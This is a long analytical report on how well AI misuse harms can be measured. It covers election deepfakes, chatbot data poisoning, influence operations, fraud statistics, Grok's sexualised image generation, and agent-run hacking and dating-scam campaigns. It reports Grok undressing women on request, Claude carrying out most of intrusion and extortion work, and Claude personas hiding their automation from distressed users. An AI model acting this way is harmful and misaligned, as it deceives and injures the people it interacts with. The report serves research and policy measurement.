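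El-Sayed and Talarico both won. More than 90 per cent of the spending had supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). A Democratic strategist suggested that the advertisements had been too absurd to work. In March, strategists and experts had told Reuters that such advertisements seemed effective. Neither judgement appears to be based on comparing voters who saw the advertisements with similar voters who did not.

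The election results can't replace that comparison. Democrats won across the country, so a Republican who lost after using AI advertisements might have lost by more or by less without them. Ken Paxton, Talarico's opponent, had earlier beaten Senator John Cornyn in the Republican primary, where an AI advertisement showed Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. Neither that victory nor Paxton's defeat in November shows whether his deepfakes worked.

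### Chatbots as a source of election news

Voters also get election information directly from AI models. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) describes a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. About two in five had already received election details in an AI search summary, but only 1 per cent called AI their most credible source.

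The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about rigged machines and mass voter fraud. But most of them could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had produced the material themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a video is real may therefore get the wrong answer.

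Such mistakes become misuse when somebody causes them on purpose. In a data-poisoning attack, a propagandist plants false material in the sources that a chatbot learns from or searches. The Alan Turing Institute lists these attacks among the factors that worsened AI misuse in the 2025 elections. Prensa Libre's *Rusia, China e Irán usan IA para influir en las elecciones* describes concern before the midterms that foreign rivals would try to influence what chatbots told people who used them for searches.

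Domestic groups openly pursue a similar goal. Run for Something, a left-wing advocacy group, launched a platform that tracks models' output about candidates and recommends ways to change it. The Center for Campaign Innovation, a right-wing group, studied which sources the models cite. Publishing accurate pages that chatbots can retrieve is ordinary campaigning, but the same research would also help someone plant false ones.

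Planted material could do more harm than an ordinary fake article because the propagandist doesn't have to find the readers. One successful page might affect everyone who asks a chatbot about a candidate. The attempts are easier to document than the results, since only the chatbot companies have records of the answers each user received.

### How far covert operations spread

OpenAI rates the reach of influence operations on the Brookings Institution's six-level Breakout Scale. Category Two operations are active on several platforms, but there is no evidence that real people picked up or widely shared their content (Engadget, *OpenAI shut down an Iranian influence op that used ChatGPT*). Category Three operations show some signs of a genuine audience (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). The two highest-rated cases in the table come from an October 2026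 report, whose ratings appear in Fakti.bg's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda* (2026).

| Operation and date of OpenAI's report | Route to an audience | Evidence of reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2035, Iran (August 2024) | Five fake news sites and about a dozen social-media accounts | Most posts got few or no likes, shares or comments | 2 |
| International Burke Institute, Russia (August 2026) | A fake think tank, social-media posts and Telegram channels | Few views for typical posts; generally 10,000 to 20,000 followers per Telegram channel | Low end of 3 |
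| Bogus Bylines, Iran (October 2026) | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen real publications | The publications' own readers | 4 |
| Dark Clark, Russia (October 2026) | A research centre with local staff in Latin America | Some claims prompted fact checks or official denials | 5 |

Bogus Bylines offered editors articles by seven invented journalists. Its operators also generated social media comments, but these drew little interaction, and the articles gave the campaign its best chance of a larger audience, according to Moise (2026), in *ChatGPT, folosit într-o campanie de propagandă iraniană*. Middle East Monitor, one of the publications that ran the articles, had nearly two million Facebook followers, though this does not show how many people read them. VOA's *Open AI says Iranian regime used ChatGPT to create fake articles* notes that Middle East Monitor later took the articles down.

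VOA attributes the campaign to agents of the Iranian regime. But according to Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media*, OpenAI could not establish who was behind it and thought the activity was consistent with a commercial firm selling influence.

Dark Clark has the highest rating OpenAI has given an operation it disrupted, but AI played a modest part in it. Russian operators used a fake identity to run the research centre, whose employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. They produced most of its original content, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports, and also for help with some fake documents and audio scripts. The Burke Institute likewise filled its website largely with copied academic work. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found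 that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet.

The Breakout Scale measures how far a whole operation spread, so a high rating doesn't mean that AI was responsible or that anyone changed their mind. The rise from Category Two to Category Five is weak evidence of a trend, because OpenAI publishes only selected cases. Storm-2035 returned after its ban, and OpenAI's June 2025 report covers it again under the heading "Recidivist Influence Activity".

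Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, studied three China-linked groups of accounts on X during the US midterms and found that most of the attention they received came from within their own circles, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. A long-running Russian operation, Doppelgänger, published more than 150,000 posts on X aimed at American, Israeli and French elections.

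The Russian group Storm-1516 reached more people with much less material. In October 2026 a new account with few followers posted two fake videos about a Democratic Senate candidate. Fifteen suspected bots shared the post at once, and about 12 hours later three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that this video had roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours. X suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two removed their posts. Many of the views may have come from people who scrolled past, or from outside the candidate's state.

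### The case that distribution and demand are the limits

The contrast between Doppelgänger's 150,000 posts and two videos from Storm-1516 fits an argument that Kapoor and Narayanan made before the midterms. AI reduces the cost of making false content, but that cost was already low. The hard part is getting people to see it, and an extra article competes with other content for the same readers. If 10,000 people follow a propaganda site, a hundred versions of a story will still reach about 10,000 people.

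Campaigns would still have to buy airtime even if AI made advertisements free to produce. One maker of campaign advertisements said that AI had reduced the cost of one scene from about $2 million to $200,000, IBTimes UK reports. But sponsors spent an average of more than $600,000 promoting each AI advertisement in the midterms ($187 million ÷ 300).

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that misinformation succeeds mostly with people who already share its outlook. These people are less sceptical of it and may pass it on even if they know it is false. Schneier, in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, agrees and describes sharing as a form of social signalling. A crude fake can serve that purpose as well as a realistic one, which would explain why old photographs and even video-game footage have worked. People who don't share the outlook will reject the message however well a model writes it.

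In *Don't Panic Yet*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that other factors, including politicians' own willingness to mislead, largely overshadowed AI in the elections of 2023 and 2024. PolitiFact reports that two of the main falsehoods late in the 2024 American campaign, about migrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, did not depend on AI to spread. A politician who repeats a rumour on television reaches an audience that an anonymous network of accounts can't easily match.

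This argument explains the observations well, including why many operations that produced a great deal of text failed. If reaching an audience is the bottleneck, a developer that stops a model from writing propaganda will achieve less than a social network that stops paid influencers from spreading it.

But AI can also reduce the work of distribution. The operators of Bogus Bylines had ChatGPT adapt each article to a publication's rules and write the email to the editor. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another case in which operators asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social networks. Both tasks used to take staff time. A chatbot with millions of users is also a distribution channel itself, because a planted falsehood that it repeats can reach those users without an influencer.

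The claim about demand is strongest for messages meant to win over opponents. It is weaker for practical falsehoods, such as a wrong closing time for a polling station, which voters can believe whatever their politics. Kapoor and Narayanan say that their analysis may fit best in polarised countries with close races, where the main parties already reach voters equally well. They also exclude the four financial scams in the database, because a more convincing video may make a real difference to whether a scam works. The limited success of propaganda is therefore weak evidence that losses from fraud will be small.

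### Why an unchanged election proves little

AI has not visibly changed the result of any election, but its harm may not be small, because an effect too small to detect can still decide a close race. Suppose that 4 million people vote and the winner leads by 8,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. If fakes persuaded just over 4,000 people to switch to the winner, they decided the election. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people could not detect that shift, which is about one voter in a thousand, because its margin of error is about three percentage points either way. In a landslide, ten times as many people could switch without affecting who won.

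The midterms were a landslide for the Democrats, so we can learn little from them about a close race. The CETaS finding of no measurable effect has the same limit. It is good evidence against a large shift in votes, which polls and results would probably have shown, but weak evidence against a shift of one voter in a thousand.

Some operations may have escaped notice. The United States has closed two bodies that worked on foreign influence, one at the FBI and one under the Director of National Intelligence. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that cooperation between federal officials, states and companies has also weakened. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set up election units, CNA reports, but Meta and other social networks have also reduced their safety teams. Researchers find private messaging apps especially hard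 to monitor.

Operators who switch between models are also harder to count. OpenAI found that an influence operation Anthropic exposed in 2025 was linked to the same actor as one it had disrupted the year before. Without that link, the two operations would have looked like the work of separate actors.

Election results also do not measure the success of operations with other aims. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *【美国中期选举】美情报人士：中俄伊利用生成式AI介入选举*, Iranian operators tried to undermine trust in the American electoral system as a whole. Other operations tried to change opinion on broad issues, such as aid to Ukraine, rather than the result in one district. Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University told CNA that the greater danger was "slowly eroding" trust in institutions.

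Deepfakes could plausibly reduce trust in democracy, but the evidence is thin. In one survey, 61 per cent of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms, NHPR reports. Concern is not the same as distrust, and people may have become concerned because of warnings about deepfakes rather than deepfakes themselves. *Don't Panic Yet* also raises the possibility that alarm about AI could itself reduce trust in democracy. Separating the effect of deepfakes from the effect of alarm about them would require surveying the same people over several elections and recording what each of them had seen.

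Almost everyone who reports on AI and elections has an interest in a particular conclusion. Threat intelligence companies benefit when a threat looks serious. OpenAI looks vigilant when it finds an operation and responsible when the operation reached few people, although its Category Five rating went against its interest in reporting limited reach. Consultants want to sell the next round of advertisements. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted before 2024 that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation, so their study supported their own forecast, but they linked to the database they used so that others can check the classification.

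Social networks hold the best evidence, because they know which users saw a fake and what those users did next. *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) relays a CETaS proposal to require the networks to give researchers access to data on harmful disinformation campaigns. With that data, researchers could compare people who saw a fake with similar people who nearly saw it but did not, and estimate effects far too small to show in an election result.

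## Fraud losses and image abuse in official and independent counts

Fraud leaves a clearer record than propaganda because victims usually know how much they lost, and some tell the police or their bank. But they rarely know how the scammer wrote the messages. Most statistics therefore cover all fraud, while a few are meant to count only fraud in which criminals used AI. None measures the losses that would not have happened without AI.

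### Complaints to the FBI

People and businesses reported losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26 per cent more than the year before, according to the bureau's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Fraud accounted for about 85 per cent of that sum.

For the first time, the bureau also counted complaints it labelled "AI Related". There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3 per cent of total losses. A complaint gets this label if it refers to AI, even if there is no evidence that the scammer used a model.

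This method misses every victim who did not notice the AI. The FBI compares $632 million in AI-related investment losses with more than $8 billion in all investment losses, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The method can also overcount, because someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" platform would probably mention AI in the complaint even if the swindlers had not used it. Investment scams make up 71 per cent of the AI-related losses, so the overcount could be large.

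The average loss in complaints that mention AI was about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints. The difference looks much less consistent within each type of crime, so the higher average may not mean that AI helps criminals take more from each victim.

| Type of crime | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, complaints that mention AI | Share of losses in complaints that mention AI |
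|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $118,500 | $145,100 | 7.3 per cent |
| Business email compromise (fake payment instructions) | $123,000 | $224,100 | 1.0 per cent |
| Fake technical support | $44,700 | $33,900 | 0.9 per cent |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $40,100 | $30,400 | 2.0 per cent |

Romance-scam victims who mentioned AI lost about a quarter less than romance-scam victims in general. The overall average loss is high largely because investment fraud, where losses are large with or without AI, is common among the AI-related complaints. The figures for individual crimes are incomplete, since they add up to only $799 million of the $893 million.

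Cloned-voice fraud makes up a small part of recorded losses. Victims of "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, reported AI-related losses of just over $5 million. That figure excludes victims who never learned that the voice was synthetic or were too embarrassed to report the scam.

The growth in total losses also does not show how much AI has contributed. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 64 per cent in 2021 and 49 per cent in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They then grew by 21 to 33 per cent a year. AI may still have added to the later losses, because growth might have slowed further without it.

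### How much fraud goes unreported

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, collects reports from the public and from nearly 180 other sources. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress by Lois Greisman, puts the 2025 total at 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses. One of the sources is the FBI's complaint centre, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice. The FTC's headline figures do not separate scams that used AI from those that did not.

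Greisman cited research finding that only 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Allowing for unreported fraud, the FTC estimates that consumers may have lost as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times what they reported that year.

Someone who loses $200,000 to fraud is probably more likely to report it than someone who loses $20, so unreported losses are probably smaller on average. Multiplying reported losses by 20 because one victim in 20 complains would therefore probably overstate the total. Depending on the method, the FTC's estimate of 2024 losses among people aged 60 and over ranges from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*.

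Surveys can count victims who never filed a complaint. Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026) describes a study of more than 5,100 adults, carried out with the Stop Scams Alliance. About 6 per cent had been victims, equivalent to 15 million people nationally. That is only about 300 people in the sample, so each represents roughly 50,000 victims. One respondent who lost $100,000 would add about $5 billion to the national estimate unless the researchers adjusted for extreme answers.

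The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, instead scaled up the FBI's figures. Its *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, published in July 2026, estimates AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Both this figure and the group's total are about seven times the FBI's, so the group appears to assume that victims who would mention AI are as likely to report a crime as other victims. Scaling up also preserves any error in the FBI's AI label. If a third of the labelled losses involved no AI, a third of the $6.3 billion would be wrong too.

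### British bank data

British figures come mainly from banks, card issuers and other members of the industry body UK Finance, which report both fraudulent payments that customers did not authorise and scams in which customers sent the money themselves. Criminals stole £1.28 billion ($1.72 billion) in 2025, 4 per cent more than in 2024, according to Payment Expert's *UK Finance* (2026). Confirmed cases rose by 11 per cent to a record 4.06 million.

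UK Finance (2026) counts each defrauded card or account as a case, so one victim with three stolen cards counts as three cases. The average loss per case fell to about £315 because cases grew faster than losses. Cheaper attempts on less wealthy targets could explain the fall, but so could a rise in ordinary card theft.

Bank records are more reliable than memory for the amount and date of a payment, but they miss losses that customers never report and money that moves outside the member companies, for example through some cryptocurrency services. They also don't include the conversation that led to a payment, so they cannot show on their own whether a chatbot wrote the messages, and the headline totals don't specify what share of losses involved AI.

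### The $442 billion estimate

Global totals are much less certain. INTERPOL's March 2026 threat assessment quotes worldwide fraud losses of $442 billion for 2025. Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* reproduces a passage in which INTERPOL calls this only "one estimate" and warns that many victims do not report fraud. Elsewhere INTERPOL attributes the figure to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance.

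The Global Anti-Scam Alliance and Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-prevention software, surveyed 46,000 adults in 42 markets. The alliance's *Global Scams on the Rise* (2025) reports that 23 per cent of respondents said they had lost money to scams in the past year. In New Zealand, for example, 1,000 members of a research panel answered a 15-minute online questionnaire (Global Anti-Scam Alliance, *State of Scams New Zealand Report*). Such a survey can reach people who never complained to the police, but it relies on respondents' memory and their own idea of what a scam is.

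A year earlier, the alliance had put global losses at $1.03 trillion, according to European Business Magazine's *Global Anti-Scam Alliance and Feedzai Unveil 2024 Global State of Scams Report* (2024). Fraud probably did not fall by 57 per cent in a year when American and British losses rose, so most of the difference likely comes from how the survey measured losses. The alliance has since revised its method again, for 2026, to "get closer to the truth", according to its *Measuring What Matters*. The $442 billion figure is therefore useful as a sign that losses are very large, but not for calculating a trend.

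### Is AI fraud 4.5 times more profitable?

INTERPOL (2026) lists as a key finding that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. The assessment itself is more cautious, and Help Net Security reports the claim as something that investigators "believe".

INTERPOL's summary gives no source for the ratio, but Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, has published the same one. Its researchers compared scam operations that had paid sellers of AI tools in cryptocurrency with operations that had no visible payments of this kind. Investment Executive reports that the first group took in an average of $3.2 million per operation and the second $719,000, a ratio of about 4.5.

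These figures are takings before spending on staff, equipment and the AI tools. The second group may also include scammers who used a free chatbot or paid for one by card. AI use was also not randomly assigned. Large, well-organised gangs can afford more tools of every kind, and they would take in more money than small ones even if the tools did nothing.

Other figures from the same analysis support that explanation. The operations linked to AI sellers made 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the others, according to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*. They were about nine times as active but took in only 4.5 times as much. If both kinds of operation lasted equally long, the AI-linked ones earned about half as much per transfer. The Next Web concludes that AI lets an operation reach more people and defraud more of those it reaches. The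 figures are consistent with wider reach, but they do not show that a larger share of the people reached became victims.

A better test would follow the same gangs before and after they first bought AI tools, and compare them with similar gangs that never did. Chainalysis's result supports running that test, but it does not show that AI multiplies a scammer's income by 4.5. Multiplying total fraud by that number would therefore not give a sound estimate of how much fraud AI has caused.

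### Sexualised images

Financial losses are an even poorer measure of image abuse. In 2025 the FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual pictures of the victim. Most of these pictures may not involve AI, though INTERPOL warns that criminals now use it to make explicit images from publicly available photographs. People under 20 filed 11,316 of the reports and lost a total of $1.3 million, or about $115 each.

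The bureau also received 214 AI-related complaints about crimes against children, with combined losses of $9,866. The average romance scam caused four times that loss, so dollar losses alone are a poor measure of the harm.

The most widely reported case of AI image abuse involved xAI's chatbot, Grok. In late December 2025, the social network X made it easy for users to edit photographs posted by other people with Grok. Users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and it often did so in public replies.

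The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its researchers examined a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million and scaled up the results. The sample is large enough to give a precise estimate for adults. The estimate for children is based on only about 100 images, so the true number could be between about 18,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone, and mistakes in judging age could add to that error.

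The New York Times estimated more conservatively that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days were sexualised images of women. The two totals differ partly because they cover different periods and different kinds of image. Neither total measures the number of victims, because one woman may appear in hundreds of pictures, and other pictures may show invented people or users who edited photographs of themselves.

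Governments reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. California's attorney general announced one into xAI two days later, and the European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January.

The company first limited image generation on X to paying customers. In mid-January it said it would stop all users from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, and would block the creation of such images where they were illegal. It could have tested for this misuse before release by uploading a photograph of a clothed, consenting adult and asking Grok to undress them. A restriction would also have caused honest users little inconvenience.

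Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, confirmed 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. More searching might explain part of the increase, but it is very unlikely to explain a rise of more than 260-fold. The count is a minimum because it omits videos that nobody reported or found, and it does not measure how many people watched each one.

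The American state laws measure catastrophic risk in deaths, serious injuries and property losses. A fake nude humiliates the person in it but usually causes none of these, so even 3 million of them add nothing to the total under those definitions. Valuing each image at $334 would bring the total for Grok to just over $1 billion, but a legislator could equally choose $10 or $10,000. It would make more sense to count the people affected and how seriously they were harmed, or to name the harm directly, as the EU's Code of Practice does in its examples.

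### How much AI would have to cause

Fraud losses can at least be compared with the thresholds. The table shows the share of each yearly total that AI would have to cause to reach $1 billion, the threshold in the state laws, or $200 billion, a low reading of the "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This comparison adds separate frauds together, which the state laws do not allow.

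| Estimate | Yearly total | AI share needed for $1 billion | AI share needed for $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Finance, 2025 | $1.72 billion | 58 per cent | Out of reach |
| FTC, reported losses, 2025 | $15.9 billion | 6.3 per cent | Out of reach |
| FBI, reported losses, 2025 | $20.9 billion | 4.8 per cent | Out of reach |
| Gallup, American adults, 2025 | $68 billion | 1.5 per cent | Out of reach |
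| FTC, highest estimate, 2024 | $195.9 billion | 0.5 per cent | Just out of reach (102 per cent) |
| Global Anti-Scam Alliance, 2025 | $442 billion | 0.2 per cent | 45 per cent |

AI-caused fraud may well exceed $1 billion a year in the United States. Losses that the FBI labels as AI-related come to $893 million, although the label covers cases where AI was mentioned, whether or not it caused the loss. If Gallup's estimate of total fraud losses is roughly right, AI would need to cause only one in every 68 dollars lost to reach $1 billion. AI fraud could therefore plausibly reach the amount in the state laws every year if those laws counted total losses instead of losses from a single incident.

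Even on the alliance's estimate, AI would have to cause almost half of the world's fraud losses to reach the higher figure of $200 billion in one year, and no available evidence supports a share that large. If AI caused 10 per cent of the losses in Gallup's estimate, or $6.8 billion a year, the total would take about 29 years to reach $200 billion.

### What better data would require

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that scams, blackmail and intimate images made with AI are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited.

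The US government has no single estimate even for ordinary scams. Seto Bagdoyan of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told lawmakers in March 2026 that the agencies had no common definition of a scam. Bagdoyan (2026) explains in *Consumer Protection* that the FBI's complaint form has no fixed field for scams, so the bureau had to compile a total for 2023 specially. It came to about 589,000 complaints and $10.55 billion in losses. His office has recommended a shared definition and a government-wide estimate since April 2025. The FBI disagreed with both recommendations, and Bagdoyan reports that it and the FTC have since raised concerns such as the agencies' different legal powers.

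A shared definition would make the totals comparable but would not show which scammers used AI. To find that out, investigators would need evidence from the scammers, such as seized computers or accounts that developers have banned. If police forces gave developers a random sample of scam messages from confirmed cases, each developer could search its records for them and report how many its models had written. The search would miss messages from open-weight models, so it would give only a minimum for the share written with AI, but that would still be a far better measure than whether the victim happened to mention AI.

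## Case reports of AI agents running whole campaigns

A swindler who uses a chatbot still has to send each message himself, read the reply and ask for the next one. An AI agent can do all of this, and can also look up targets, change its approach when they hesitate and keep a record of what each one has said. Farid Zahran, a consultant quoted in The National's *AI agents are helping criminals to commit cyber crimes more cheaply* (2026), says agents are "now doing the work, not just advising".

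One person can run a misuse campaign that once needed a team, mainly because an agent can make many more attempts. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI models or security products, and it covers hacking much better than fraud.

### Two cases from 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who had Claude Code, the company's programming agent, carry out operations on victims' networks in a scheme to steal data and extort money. The Japan Times (2025) reports at least 17 victims, including government bodies, health-care providers and emergency services, and ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000. Claude also assessed stolen financial records to help decide how much to demand. If all 17 had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1 per cent of California's $1 billion threshold.

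The second case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in September 2025. Some intrusions succeeded, and Anthropic banned the accounts involved, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

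That percentage depends on how the work is measured. If a person spends an hour choosing 30 targets and an agent works for days attacking them, the agent does nearly all the work, but the person has decided who will be harmed. Outside researchers also doubted the emphasis on autonomy. Dan Goodin's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), in Ars Technica, reports that some compared the AI's contribution to that of hacking tools in use for decades. They also asked why attackers would get so much more out of the models than honest users do.

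Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the attackers had to check its results. MITRE, a non-profit, lists the campaign in its public catalogue of cyberattack methods and notes that human operators divided the attacks into separate tasks. But the catalogue draws on published reports, so the entry does not independently confirm Anthropic's account.

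### Hacking campaigns in 2026

Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that by September 2026, Anthropic was saying that people often oversaw cyberattacks rather than carrying them out themselves. Two other cases came from researchers who found material the criminals had left online. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers a system called exploit_agent, which Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) explains in more detail. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* covers a gang known as CyberCartel, which the security start-up Straiker investigated.

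| Campaign | Targets | Work done by AI | Human role | Result | Account from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | A software provider and about 200 of its customers | Nearly all of it | Set general goals and often left the details to the AI | Theft of data belonging to the customers | Anthropic |
| A lone hacktivist, spring 2026 | 42 organisations, including European parties, media and think tanks | Scouting, reviewing code and checking results | Set the agents' tasks and published stolen data | Internal access to at least 14 targets | Anthropic |
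| CyberCartel, reported in October 2026 | More than 400 financial organisations in Latin America | Collecting passwords and customer data, and entering bank accounts | Limited involvement | Thousands of records; number of successful breaches unknown | Straiker, through Business Today |
| exploit_agent, reported in November 2026 | Apparently French media, entertainment and education websites | Finding flaws, writing attacks and launching them | Built and configured the system | Stolen data on the operator's server | Google, through Help Net Security |

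The exploit_agent case is the best evidence of full automation, because Google found no human involvement between the release of a software fix and an attack on sites that had not installed it. The strongest label for the case is in the title of Otto (2026), *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. But a comment on the operator's server described the system as a "pilot", and someone still had to build it and decide what to do with the stolen data.

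The CyberCartel figures need more caution. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* says the gang stole passwords and details from over 400 institutions, but Business Today explains that 400 is the number of targets. Straiker found a database of 4,493 records, including 903 account numbers, but did not name the banks. Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) concludes that the damage and the accusations against those responsible need independent corroboration.

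Google and Straiker both sell protection against such attacks. Anthropic's interests are mixed, because a dramatic case shows that its investigators are effective but also that its product helped criminals.

Anthropic notes that, in its cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money. It adds that greater autonomy did not necessarily mean greater damage, since a human directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions. Automation mainly reduced the labour and skill each campaign needed, so less valuable targets became worth attacking.

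According to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat-intelligence group, said attackers were exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a much larger scale, though not necessarily with new methods. This fits the pattern of diffuse misuse.

### Fraud run largely by agents

The best documented fraud campaign run largely by AI is the network of fake dating apps in Anthropic's September report. A Chinese studio built more than 20 apps and advertised the people on them as real. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Users bought coins to keep chatting. The studio instructed the personas never to disclose that they were automated, and its software recorded which users had begun to suspect they were talking to AI.

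Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or roughly 94 for each user. Sending that many by hand would have taken about 350 people, each typing one message a minute for eight hours a day, every day.

The studio still needed people. About one profile in four belonged to a paid worker, who could video call users or follow them on social media when they wanted proof that the app was genuine. Another company's model suggested replies for these workers.

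Anthropic gave no figure for the users' losses. Paying for a few more messages probably costs much less than a fake investment, so the campaign may have reached a great many people without taking much money from each. Some harm would not show up in the payments. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and Claude stayed in character even though its written reasoning had identified the harm.

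Other large scams in 2026 still depended on human workers. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Poipet Scam Network Using ChatGPT Across Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026) describes a Cambodian operation that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, advertise jobs, and record its workers' debts. The operation may have dealt with hundreds of targets. OpenAI found references to victims who had lost thousands of dollars but could not verify them.

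Scam compounds in Myanmar also combine AI with human labour. Former workers told the Associated Press that ChatGPT and Gemini helped them handle several targets at once and press for payment within four days of first contact, according to IBTimes UK's *'Everyone Is a Robot There', Criminals Use ChatGPT, Gemini and Starlink*. One used the phrase "everyone is a robot there" to describe people who relied on chatbots.

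Security experts told The National that an agent can manage many conversations, but that a person may have to take over when a target grows suspicious, and that people still control how the money is collected. These cases fit that account. The dating network avoided much of this problem by taking small payments inside an app. A gang that wants someone's life savings has to win much more trust and then move a large sum without the bank stopping it.

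### Swarms of AI personas

Schroeder and colleagues (2026) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in Science, that agents could also transform influence operations. They define a swarm as a group of AI personas with lasting identities and memories that pursue a shared goal and adapt to people's reactions with little human direction. Older networks of fake accounts often repeat the same text, which makes them easier to detect. A swarm could give each persona its own voice, place it in an existing online community, test different messages and drop those that fail.

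The danger they stress most is false consensus. People judge what is normal or true partly by what others seem to believe, so a swarm might change opinions even if no single message is very persuasive. It might also avoid the difficulty of finding an audience, because its personas would join existing conversations. The article is a warning about what agents could do, so it cannot show how well a swarm would work.

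The influence operations observed so far fall well short of this. Anthropic traced one network to a French advertising agency. It had about 70 fake news sites, 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 accounts that posted comments. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible response. Anthropic rated the network Category Two on the Breakout Scale. It was closer to a production line than a swarm, because it wrote articles to a fixed format and promoted them through the accounts.

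An investment fraud comes closer to the kind of false consensus Schroeder and colleagues describe. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered Truman Show Operation Industrializes Investment Fraud* describes an operation that the security company Check Point found in October 2025. It invited people to join investment groups on WhatsApp, each with two AI-generated experts and about 90 AI-generated members. The members celebrated invented profits and sometimes reassured the victim in private. After several weeks, the victim received an invitation to a fake trading platform.

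This case shows that criminals already surround a victim with invented supporters, but it is not evidence that the same method could change a whole community's politics. A WhatsApp group created by swindlers contains few people who might object. In a real community, the personas would have to compete with genuine members and avoid the platform's moderators.

### Is one campaign a single incident?

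SB 53's clause on AI conduct without meaningful human oversight lists theft alongside cyberattacks and extortion. If one agent defrauded 10,000 people of $3,000 each, the clause would therefore treat that fraud the same way as automated hacking.

Even if the agent's 10,000 frauds count as one incident, the $30 million loss is far below the $1 billion threshold, as it would be for a human gang. To exceed the threshold, the agent would have to take more than $100,000 from each of the 10,000 victims, or $3,000 from each of more than 333,000.

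A campaign of that size is conceivable. If the dating network had kept reaching 25,000 new people every two weeks, it would have reached 650,000 in a year and would have needed about $1,540 from each to pass the threshold. But there is no evidence that it took nearly that much, and none of the other agent-run campaigns described here has verified losses close to $1 billion.

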